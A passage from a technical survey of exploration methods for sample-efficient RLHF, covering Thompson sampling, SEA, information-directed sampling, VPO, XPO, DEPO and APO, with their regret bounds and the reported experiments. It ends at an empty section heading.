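In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, the learner received 32 prompts per round from a public set of requests for help, sampled 100 responses to each from Gemini Nano, and chose one pair per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences simulated the labels, drawing each choice at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. It correctly predicted 75.5% of the helpfulness choices in human comparisons it had not been trained on.

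To test the learner, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and, for each prompt, kept the one the learned reward model scored highest. They measured the average chance that the simulator would prefer this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that passive collection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. This may be because almost any information helps while the learner can't yet tell good responses from bad, but information about responses it would never choose becomes less useful later.

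Part of the saving over passive collection may have nothing to do with uncertainty. Passive collection compares two ordinary responses, while the test requires the reward model to identify the best of 100. A rule that concentrates on high-scoring candidates trains the reward model more on the distinctions it will be tested on. Boltzmann sampling also does this, and it beat passive collection, with low temperatures working best. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried pairing the highest-scoring response with an opponent drawn by Boltzmann sampling, which was no better. Double Thompson sampling's large further improvement over these rules is therefore the experiment's best evidence that uncertainty estimates help.

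The researchers illustrate the difference with one test prompt, for which the simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Both learners favoured the wrong response at some point. The ensemble's confidence interval still allowed that the other response was better, and after 40,000 queries its estimate had moved to the correct side of 50%, while the estimate of the learner that used Boltzmann sampling had not. One prompt can't show how often this happens, and a learner loses little by choosing wrongly between two responses this close.

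The final policy used a reward model to choose from 100 responses sampled from Gemini Nano, which the experiment did not train. The policy could therefore never give a response better than the best of those samples. The win rates eventually levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the reward models.

They also suggest that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, because it grew with the number of queries. They call the plots behind this inconclusive, and the extrapolation goes far beyond the tens of thousands of queries they tested. The learner's reward model also assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which was exactly true of the simulator but may not be true of human raters.

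### Using a trained policy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, train the language model during data collection. Exact Thompson sampling would search all possible text for the response that a drawn reward model scores highest. Their method, SEA, instead samples 20 candidates from the latest version of the language model. The candidates improve as training improves the language model, so the search is no longer limited to what the starting model tends to write.

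SEA's reward model is an ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters. A randomly drawn head picks the first response, and the rule for the second depends on who will see it:

- For users, SEA draws heads until one picks a different response, as in double Thompson sampling.
- For paid raters, SEA picks the candidate whose predicted chance of winning against the first response varies most across the heads.

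Only the second of these rules resembles infomax, and it fixes one response before uncertainty is taken into account. In the blue sky example, if A scores highest under the first head drawn, the rule for raters would pair A with C, because that comparison has the higher variance. SEA can therefore still use labels on a response that is certainly not the best, although every pair includes one that is plausibly optimal.

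Each label then updates the heads and also trains the policy directly, through DPO or a similar method. If the policy trained only on these labels, it might stop generating the responses that individual heads score highly, and Thompson sampling would have little to choose from. Liu and colleagues therefore also train the policy on pairs labelled by randomly drawn heads. After the first 1,000 samples, these pairs make up about 30% of the policy's training pairs. The reward model never trains on them, so the heads can't reinforce their own mistakes.

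The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 queries and three random seeds. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues compared SEA with passive online training, which also samples from the latest policy but compares two ordinary samples. SEA reached the same win rates with a fifth to a half as many queries. It also had higher win rates at all three model sizes and with all three methods of training the policy, and the advantage was largest with DPO.

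They also reimplemented two earlier exploration methods based on DPO. APL, which selects pairs by the gap between their implicit rewards, learned much faster than passive online training with the smallest model, but only about as fast with the largest. XPO, the reward-bonus method Chen and colleagues tested, helped slightly with the smallest model but not with the larger ones. These results suggest that an exploration method's gains on a small model may not carry over to a larger one, although SEA's did across the sizes tested.

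In tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing pairs with the ensemble improved on passive online training, and adding the heads' own labels improved the results further. Choosing the best of several responses at test time raised performance again. A version with a fixed policy, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' system, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

The most informative test compared three rules for choosing pairs:

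| Rule | Quality of responses shown during learning | Quality of final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two Thompson draws | Best | Worst |
| One Thompson draw and the most uncertain opponent | Between the other two | Best |
| Pair with the most uncertain reward difference | Worst | Between the other two |

The ranking for the final policy differs from Dwaracherla and colleagues' result, in which two Thompson draws beat infomax. One likely reason is that the pairs in SEA train the policy as well as the reward model. Liu and colleagues suggest that two similarly good responses produce smaller DPO updates, which agrees with Melikidze and colleagues' finding that pairs with a large gap in quality make better training data. Another possible reason is that the candidates came from an improving policy, so the uncertain ones may have been less likely to be poor. The experiments differ in too many other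 ways to show which explanation is right.

Label noise is another difference. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues always gave the label to the response with the higher reward, so one comparison was enough to show which of two responses was better. When they tested the methods again with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the results were more variable. SEA again performed best, but APL and XPO swapped places. APL learned quickly at first and then fell behind passive online training, while XPO eventually overtook it.

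### Regret bounds for Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling has no explicit bonus for uncertain responses, so its regret proofs need another way to ensure enough exploration. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) proves a regret bound for linear rewards. The learner draws two sets of weights independently and shows the best response under each, even if the two responses are the same.

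Suppose the weights $\theta$ select response $y^1$, the other draw selects $y^2$, and $y^*$ is truly best. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be a reward difference under the drawn weights and $\Delta_*$ the true one. The loss from $y^1$ is then

$$\underbrace{\Delta_\theta(y^1,y^2)-\Delta_*(y^1,y^2)}_{\text{error on the pair shown}}\;-\;\underbrace{\big[\Delta_\theta(y^1,y^2)-\Delta_*(y^*,y^2)\big]}_{\text{optimism}}.$$

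Labels reduce the error on the pairs shown, but they may not correct a lack of optimism. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, but the drawn weights give it −1. The learner shows two other responses, which both have a reward of 0 under the true and the drawn weights. The drawn weights predict this comparison as well as the true weights do, so the label provides no reason to change them, even though the loss is 1.

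*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that ordinary Thompson sampling can draw optimistic models too rarely in the worst case. Its remedy is to make such models more likely. Li and colleagues adapt this to comparisons by drawing each set of weights with probability proportional to

$$p_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_s L_s(\theta)+\mu\sum_s\max_y\Delta_\theta(y,\tilde y_s)\Big).$$

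Here $p_0$ is the prior, $L_s$ is the log-loss on the label from round $s$, and $\tilde y_s$ is the response the other draw selected in that round. The last term, called the Feel-Good term, favours weights under which some response to each past prompt would have been much better than $\tilde y_s$.

The theorem sets $\mu=1/(10e^B\sqrt T)$, where all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$. Suppose $B=1$ and two sets of weights fit the labels equally well and have the same prior probability. If one predicts a maximum advantage that averages 0.5 higher over the past prompts, the Feel-Good term makes it about six times as likely as the other after all 10,000 rounds.

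With this term, expected cumulative average regret is of order $e^Bd\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The earlier optimistic bounds had $\kappa$ in place of $e^B$, which is roughly $\sqrt\kappa$. For rewards between −5 and 5, this reduces the factor from about 22,000 to about 148.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ when the responses' feature vectors fill the unit ball. This lower bound is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt d$ than Bengs and colleagues' bound for features of length at most 1, and it matches the upper bound in $d$ and $T$. The result is consistent with the $\sqrt{dT\log N}$ bounds because its hard case has exponentially many responses.

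The guarantee is too loose to predict how many labels a developer would need. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1 and a uniform prior, the full formula exceeds the largest possible regret until about 4.5 million rounds. The proof also assumes the two draws are independent, so it doesn't cover the version that redraws until the responses differ.

In simulations with 5, 10 and 15 features, 32 responses and 2,500 rounds, the algorithm had much lower regret than three optimistic algorithms. It also did well with $\mu=0$, which is ordinary Thompson sampling. The Feel-Good term may therefore matter more for the proof than in typical problems, though random simulations are unlikely to include the worst cases it guards against. Li and colleagues draw the weights by taking repeated gradient steps with added random noise. This takes little computation for 15 weights but a lot for a large reward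 model, so the language-model systems draw from an ensemble instead.

### Trading reward for information

Infomax ignores the reward of the responses it shows, and Thompson sampling doesn't measure how much a label would teach. Information-directed sampling takes both into account. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply it to RLHF. In each round, their learner chooses the policy that maximises

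$$\mathbb E[\text{reward of }\pi]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,I_\pi,$$

where the expectation is over the plausible reward models and $I_\pi$ is the information that the round would provide about which of them is right. A poor response can still be worth showing, but only if it is informative enough to make up for the lost reward. The opponent always comes from a fixed baseline policy.

Qi and colleagues group similar reward models together and measure information only about a simplified model for each group, so that the algorithm avoids learning distinctions that barely affect the reward. They also give an approximate version that skips this step and can use standard training methods such as PPO.

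For linear contextual dueling bandits, Qi and colleagues derive a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$, compared with $d\sqrt T$ for Li and colleagues' algorithm. However, Qi and colleagues bound Bayesian regret, which is an average over reward functions drawn from the prior, while Li and colleagues' bound holds for every reward function in the class. Qi and colleagues also leave out the regret of the baseline's responses, which would grow in proportion to $T$ if the baseline stayed worse than the best policy.

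The $\sqrt{dT}$ rate also omits a factor for the size of the reward class, and it holds only for sufficiently large $T$ and up to an additive constant that the theorem doesn't calculate. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the learner's beliefs converge to the true environment as data accumulate. Qi and colleagues explain that the bound has no $\kappa$ because this assumption replaces a limit on the slope of the choice curve, but the assumption doesn't make lopsided comparisons more informative.

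The information term, $I_\pi$, has a related problem. Qi and colleagues define it to include information from the responses' numerical rewards as well as from the choice between them, but the learner never sees those rewards. A response far better than the baseline could therefore appear very informative, even though a label on that pair would provide almost no information.

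## Pairing a strong response with an exploratory one

Double Thompson sampling draws both responses by the same rule. An asymmetric design instead takes one response from the best policy found so far and chooses the other for how informative the comparison could be. This design suits paid labelling, where only the final policy's loss matters. SEA's rule for paid raters applies it to individual responses, but it can also be applied to whole policies.

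### The main agent and the enhancer

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, call the two policies the main agent and the enhancer. They assume linear rewards and aim to maximise the KL-regularised objective. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the main agent $\pi^1$, the policy that maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty.
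3. Compute the enhancer $\pi^2$, the policy whose reward relative to the main agent is most uncertain, among those that might still be best.
4. For each of $m$ new prompts, sample one response from each policy and have a labeller compare them.

The third step needs a width for a pair of policies. Let $\bar\phi(x,\pi)$ be the average features of the responses that $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$. The width between two policies is then

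$$w(\pi,\pi^1)=\mathbb E_x\Big[w\big(\bar\phi(x,\pi)-\bar\phi(x,\pi^1)\big)\Big],$$

and the enhancer solves

$$\max_\pi\;\gamma\,w(\pi,\pi^1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^1)\big]\le\gamma\,w(\pi,\pi^1),$$

where $\gamma$ is the confidence radius and $\beta$ the KL coefficient. Xiong and colleagues interpret the constraint as requiring that the information gained be worth the cost of moving away from the main agent.

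The constraint also keeps the best policy $\pi^*$ in contention. The main agent is optimal under the fitted reward, so by the earlier formula for KL-regularised regret, $\pi^*$ scores exactly $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^1)]$ less than it under that reward. The fitted reward can misjudge the difference between the two policies by at most $\gamma\,w(\pi^*,\pi^1)$. Under the true reward, therefore,

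$$0\le J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi^1)\le\gamma\,w(\pi^*,\pi^1)-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^1)\big].$$

Since the right side can't be negative, $\pi^*$ satisfies the constraint. The enhancer has the largest width of the policies that satisfy it, so the main agent's loss is at most $\gamma\,w(\pi^2,\pi^1)$. As with Saha's rule, the elliptical potential lemma limits how long this width can stay large.

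In the earlier example with two features, the fitted weights were 0.8 for detail and 0.1 for formality, and the radius was 1. Response A had features $(0,0)$, B had $(1,0)$ and C had $(0,1)$. Suppose the reference policy produces each response a third of the time and $\beta=0.1$. The main agent then produces B 99.9% of the time.

| Possible enhancer | KL cost | Uncertainty relative to the main agent | Allowed? |
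|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.80 | 0.10 | No |
| Always C | 0.70 | 1.00 | Yes |

The learner would therefore compare B with C, as before. The KL penalties are almost equal to the estimated reward differences, so the constraint works here like the earlier test of whether we can be confident that B is better than each alternative.

Xiong and colleagues prove that at least one of the main agent's policies has a KL-regularised gap of order $\epsilon$ or less after a total number of labels of order

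$$\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. The theorem doesn't identify the round that produced this policy, so they choose it with a validation set. The labels arrive in about $d\log d$ batches of $\kappa^2d/\epsilon^2$ each. With ten features, weights of length at most 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, this means about 36 batches of 26,000 labels, leaving out constants. Halving $\epsilon$ makes each batch four times as large but needs no more batches. That is convenient for developers, who can have many labellers working at once and update the policies only between batches.

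The guarantee covers only the main agent, although the KL constraint moves the enhancer towards the best policy too. A simpler version of the algorithm has no enhancer and takes the second response in each pair from the reference policy. Its guarantee requires existing labelled data that covers the feature differences between the best policy and the reference policy.

The algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) compares responses from the current policy and the previous one, and adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward before computing the next policy. The newest policy therefore supplies the exploratory response, and the older policy supplies the response it is compared with.

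### Stand-ins for the enhancer

Neural reward models have no exact formula for the width, so practical systems use simpler ways to make the second response different. Xiong and colleagues describe three:

- **Different checkpoints.** Anthropic compared responses from versions of Claude saved at different points in training.
- **Different temperatures.** For Llama 2, Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are.
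- **Best-of-$n$ sampling.** The second policy samples $n$ responses from the main agent and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

Best-of-$n$ sampling stays close to the main agent's policy, with a KL divergence from it of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 when $n=8$. But it selects responses by estimated reward and ignores uncertainty. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a response, best-of-$n$ sampling will not select that response in order to correct the mistake.

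*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe for repeated rounds of RLHF in which a preference model trained on public datasets replaces human labellers. According to *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), the recipe samples eight responses per prompt and trains on the best and the worst. In the blue sky example, this rule would pair A with C, which have the highest and lowest average rewards, although no label on that pair could change which response looks best. The rule may still help because the pairs also train the policy, and a large gap in quality can be useful for training.

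Xiong and colleagues tested their approach on a three-billion-parameter model, using UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to label preferences. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 pairs collected in advance. The iterative method started with 25,000 of those pairs and collected another 52,000 over three rounds. Its final policy had an average reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO, and won 67% of comparisons between the two, as judged by UltraRM.

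In this experiment, the second response always came from the starting model, not from an enhancer. Much of the gain may not have required new labels. A method that trained its own reward model on the original 77,000 pairs, then used it to label fresh responses over several steps, reached an average reward of 2.59.

The researchers also ran three rounds with the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model, using best-of-8 sampling for exploration. The final policy won 24.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for response length, and did better than offline DPO. They did not do a matching run with two ordinary samples per prompt, so it is unclear how much the exploratory response contributed.

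### Optimism in the training loss

Another approach trains the policy so that ordinary sampling produces more exploratory responses, without an ensemble or design matrix. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that uncertainty-aware reward models add overhead.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive such a loss for their method, VPO. Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy could achieve if the reward were $r$. VPO fits the reward by minimising

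$$\mathcal L(r)-\alpha J^*(r),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the usual log-loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. If two reward models fit the labels equally well, VPO prefers the one under which a better policy seems possible. The policy that it then trains either earns the promised reward or produces comparisons that show the reward model was too optimistic.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 100 to every reward raises $J^*(r)$ by 100 but doesn't affect the log-loss, so the learner could increase the bonus without limit while learning nothing. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$.

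The rest follows from the formula behind DPO, $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z$, where $\pi$ is the optimal policy for $r$. The average of $\beta\log Z(x)$ over prompts equals $J^*(r)$. Averaging the whole formula over responses from the calibration policy therefore gives

$$0=\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+J^*(r).$$

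Substituting this into the loss, and dropping a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$, gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training minimises this loss, so the added term lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy tends to give. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses become more likely. The DPO part counteracts this where it would contradict the labels, so the responses that labellers have rarely or never compared gain the most.

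Xie and colleagues reach nearly the same loss by a different route. Their method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{XPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the second response in the $i$-th labelled pair. In the algorithm that they analyse, this response comes from the reference policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. Labellers have compared A with B many times and found them equally good, but they have never seen C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time has the same DPO loss as the reference policy. The average log probability of the second responses, all of which were A or B, falls from −0.70 to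 −3.00, which lowers the XPO loss. With $\beta=0.1$, the new policy's implicit reward for C is only 0.68 higher than for A. In the next round, labellers would see C often, and if they preferred A or B, minimising the DPO loss would reduce C's probability again.

The bonus doesn't include an estimate of how promising C is, so it would favour C just as much if C were gibberish. In a real language model, which unseen responses gain probability depends on how the network generalises from the ones it trains on.

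*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM, 2024) also adds an optimism term to the reward-fitting objective and rewrites the result as a loss on the policy. According to Cen and colleagues, SELM and XPO both amount to VPO with different calibration policies.

### Where the second response comes from

VPO samples both responses in a labelled pair from the current policy and computes the bonus with separate responses from the calibration policy. XPO uses the second response in the pair to compute the bonus too, so the source of that response matters more. Xie and colleagues warn that taking both responses from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small. Their theorem allows the second response to come from any fixed policy and from some changing ones, such as a random choice among all the policies trained so far.

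For XPO, they prove that the best of the policies from $T$ rounds has a KL-regularised gap of order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

up to logarithms. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $V_{\max}$ limits the size of their implicit rewards, and $C$ is the coverability, which measures how well a single distribution could cover the responses of all these policies. The bound doesn't require the reference policy itself to cover good responses, whereas online DPO without a bonus can fail when it does not, as the researchers show with an example of two responses.

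The proof assumes that each round finds the policy with the lowest loss. The optimism term makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may not find that policy, and Xie and colleagues expect finding it to become harder as $\beta$ approaches zero. The number of labels needed also grows with the square of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is about nine million when rewards range over 4 points.

Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's cumulative KL-regularised regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{dT}$ for linear rewards, but with a factor of $\exp(2B+B/\beta)$, where $B$ is the maximum length of the weight vector. For $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 163,000. XPO's bound avoids this explicit exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

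### What the bonus added

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They trained for three rounds, using Dong and colleagues' prompts and preference model. The baseline was the same procedure with $\alpha=0$, which is iterative DPO.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
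| DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Best and worst of 8 (Dong and colleagues) | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO was slightly worse than DPO on both chat benchmarks after the first round and about two points better after the third. Xie and colleagues caution that retraining with a different random seed can change the chat scores by three to four points. One run of each method therefore can't show that the bonus caused the difference, even though an exploration method might well start slowly.

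The model in the final row was trained on the best and worst of eight responses, so it used four times as many responses as the other methods. It beat XPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on Arena-Hard.

The experiment also departed from the theory because both responses came from the current policy, the arrangement that Xie and colleagues warn about. The later tests by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues also found little or no gain from XPO.

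Cen and colleagues give clearer evidence of exploration in a synthetic problem with ten actions and random rewards. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ had slightly higher cumulative regret in the first 100 rounds than the same method without optimism, but lower regret in the long run. They also report that VPO outperformed their baselines when training language models to summarise Reddit posts. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, with Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B as the starting models.

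### Counts and data-dependent bonuses

Count-based exploration gives an action a bonus that shrinks with the number of times $N$ the learner has tried it, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The confidence width for linear rewards generalises this bonus. If every response has its own feature and the opponent is always the same, the width for a response is exactly $1/\sqrt{\lambda+N}$. With $\lambda=1$, it falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 comparisons.

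*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies counting to RLHF. Exact counts would be of little use because a language model rarely gives the same long response twice, so almost every count would be zero. A useful count has to treat similar responses as partial repeats, and a width based on embeddings does this automatically.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use such a width to address a weakness they see in earlier bonuses. These bonuses are averages over a policy's responses, and the learner estimates them from a limited history of comparisons. If a few early labels make a good type of response look bad, the policy may soon stop producing it, and then the learner gets no new labels to correct the mistake. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons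 has a 16% chance of losing the first two.

This objection applies most directly to Chen and colleagues' bonus, which averages over responses from the policy in training. It applies less to VPO and the theoretical version of XPO, which average over responses from a fixed policy that the learner can sample as often as it likes without asking for labels. The loss also accounts for the amount of evidence to some extent, because 200 labels counteract the optimism term more than two do.

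The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DEPO, adds the following bonus to the objective that training maximises:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta_\pi(y,y')+b(y,y')\big)\Big],\qquad b(y,y')=\gamma\,w\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big).$$

$\Delta_\pi$ is the implicit reward difference, and $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is the policy that supplies the second response. Without $b$, this is Chen and colleagues' bonus for a high predicted win rate. Adding $b$ turns the prediction into an upper confidence bound, which is higher for responses that differ from their opponents in ways past comparisons haven't covered. The features come from the last layer of the frozen starting model, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers.

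### How far the theory supports DEPO

DEPO's theorem bounds the total shortfall in win rate against $\pi_{\text{sam}}$. In the worst case, the part of the bound due to exploration is of order $d\sqrt T$, with a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the weights. Zhang and colleagues also give a version for diverse data, in which this part becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{dT}{\rho}},$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The diversity $\rho$ is the smallest average squared length of the feature differences along any direction. They argue that this bound can be tighter than the worst-case one. However, the theorem also assumes that feature differences have length at most 1. Their average squared lengths along $d$ perpendicular directions then sum to at most 1, so $\rho$ can't exceed $1/d$. At that value the new expression equals $d\sqrt T$, and for any smaller value it is larger. The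 diversity assumption can therefore improve the bound only by logarithmic factors.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues also replace the radius $\gamma$ with 0.02 divided by the median width of past comparisons, so a typical pair has a bonus $b$ of about 0.02 no matter how many labels the learner has. In the theory, the confidence bonus shrinks as labels accumulate. Only the relative sizes of the practical bonuses still reflect which comparisons the data covers well.

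To avoid sampling more responses during training, the practical loss applies the bonus only to pairs that labellers have already compared. For these pairs, $b$ is a fixed number that the policy can't change. It affects training only by shifting where the learner evaluates the slope of the logistic curve, and a shift of 0.02 changes this slope by at most about 2%. As printed, the loss also raises the probability of the second response, while the theoretical bonus and XPO both lower it. This may be a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what the experiments tested.

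### DEPO's results

Zhang and colleagues used the same starting model as Xie and colleagues, trained for three rounds and had a reward model supply the labels. All the methods used the same procedure for sampling pairs.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Code problems solved: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | 36.1 | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
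| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Win-rate bonus (Chen and colleagues) | 73.2% | 40.1 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The comparison with Chen and colleagues' method is the most relevant test of the uncertainty term. DEPO beat that method by 0.9 percentage points on held-out prompts and by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the reported error ranges are 0.5 to 0.7 points. It isn't clear why the gains were this large, given how little $b$ changes the practical loss.

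The code results come from a separate experiment that started from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. In each pair, the program that passed more tests was labelled as preferred, so the labels were based on correctness rather than a reward model's scores. DEPO's advantage was about four points on easy and medium problems and half a point on hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how evenly the labelled pairs covered the 512 feature directions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even coverage, DEPO scored 0.81, compared with 0.73 for DPO and 0.77 for Chen and colleagues' method. DEPO's pairs were therefore more varied, which is what the method is designed to achieve.

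A further test compared two ways of sampling pairs for DEPO. The final win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 92.5% when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the starting model. The second method also gave a much lower average reward. Because it weakened both responses, the test doesn't show whether it helps to pair a strong response with a different kind of response. The results do suggest that an old policy is a poor substitute for an enhancer, since its responses may be easy to beat but uninformative.

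## Choosing prompts and deciding whether to ask

Most of the methods described so far choose the responses but not the prompts. A developer with a stored pool of prompts can also choose which ones to have labelled, and a learner that can already predict the labeller's answer can skip asking. Both could save labels, because labelling some prompts provides much more new information than labelling others.

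### Labelling the widest pair in the pool

Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), uses the width of a comparison to choose both the prompt and the responses. It assumes linear rewards and repeats three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights $\hat\theta_t$ to the labels collected so far.
2. For each prompt in the pool, find the pair of responses with the largest width.
3. Ask a labeller to compare the widest of all these pairs.

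After $T$ rounds, APO averages the fitted weights from every round. The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest reward under this average.

To bound the loss, suppose the final policy gives some prompt the response $y$ when $y^*$ is best. The averaged weights rank $y$ at least as high as $y^*$, so the true loss is at most the average error, over all rounds, in the estimated difference between them. In each round, this error is at most the confidence radius times the width of that pair. APO labelled the widest pair in the pool, so the width of the pair it labelled was at least as large. The elliptical potential lemma limits how large the labelled widths can be on average, and this limits the loss on every prompt at once. With high probability, the worst-prompt gap is at most of order

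$$S^{3/2}\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},$$

up to logarithms, where $S$ is the maximum length of the weight vector. With ten features and $S=1$, reward differences are at most 2 and $\kappa$ is about 9.5. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.1 then takes about 95,000 labels. With $S=5$, it takes about 28 billion.

The proof requires that APO can label any prompt in the pool in any round. Scheid and colleagues' negative result doesn't contradict it, because in their setting an adversary decides which responses are available at each step.

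APO's widths don't account for the estimated rewards, so it doesn't concentrate on responses that might be best. In the blue sky example, it would compare C with B, as infomax would. It also doesn't account for how predictable the next label is, because the matrix $H$ weights past comparisons by their slopes but the rule doesn't weight the candidate pair by its slope. If one response leads by 8 points, a label barely reduces the width, so APO may choose the same pair many times.

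For language models, Das and colleagues use a simpler version with a fixed pool of response pairs. The learner calculates every pair's width, requests labels for the $B$ widest, updates the reward model and repeats. PPO then trains the policy on the final reward model. This version measures widths with the unweighted matrix $V$, which takes less computation to update. The features come from the fine-tuned starting model and don't change with the labels, so this version, like Scheid and colleagues' method, could choose every pair in advance.

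The batches can also contain near-copies. Suppose the pool has many pairs that differ only in formality, with a width of 1, and many that differ only in politeness, with a width of 0.99. A batch of 32 would contain only formality pairs, even though a single label would reduce the width of all of them to 0.71. Melo and colleagues' term favouring varied prompts reduces this overlap.

### A hard case for uniform sampling

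Das and colleagues also construct a problem in which uniform sampling of prompts fails. The pool has $N$ prompts with two responses each. The first response's features minus the second's equal $(1,0)$ for every prompt except one, where they equal $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

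Labels on the ordinary prompts increase the weight on the first feature, but this weight counts against the better response to the odd prompt. Without a label on the odd prompt, nothing in the data leads the learner to put any weight on the second feature.

Das and colleagues set $\alpha=2\log(N-1)$. With 10,000 prompts, the better response has a reward 9.2 higher than the other and wins 99.99% of comparisons. If a learner labels 100 prompts drawn uniformly, there is a 99% chance that it misses the odd prompt and a 99% chance that all its labels on ordinary prompts favour the first response. So with probability 0.98, it puts all the weight on the first feature and picks the wrong response to the odd prompt, losing 9.2 in reward.

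APO would label the odd prompt by the second round, because a label on an ordinary prompt leaves the odd one with the largest width. If the better response wins both comparisons, one label on each kind of prompt is enough for the fitted weights to equal the true ones.

But the uniform learner's mistake affects only one prompt in 10,000, so its average loss over the pool is about 0.0009. The result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. The mistake would matter more if the pool were unrepresentative of users' requests. If the odd prompt stood for a type that made up 10% of those requests, the average loss across them would be 0.92.

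The budget also has to be small compared with the pool. With 30,000 labels, a learner that samples prompts uniformly would have a 95% chance of reaching the odd prompt. Das and colleagues accordingly limit the claim to small budgets in the abstract of the published version.

### What APO's experiments measured

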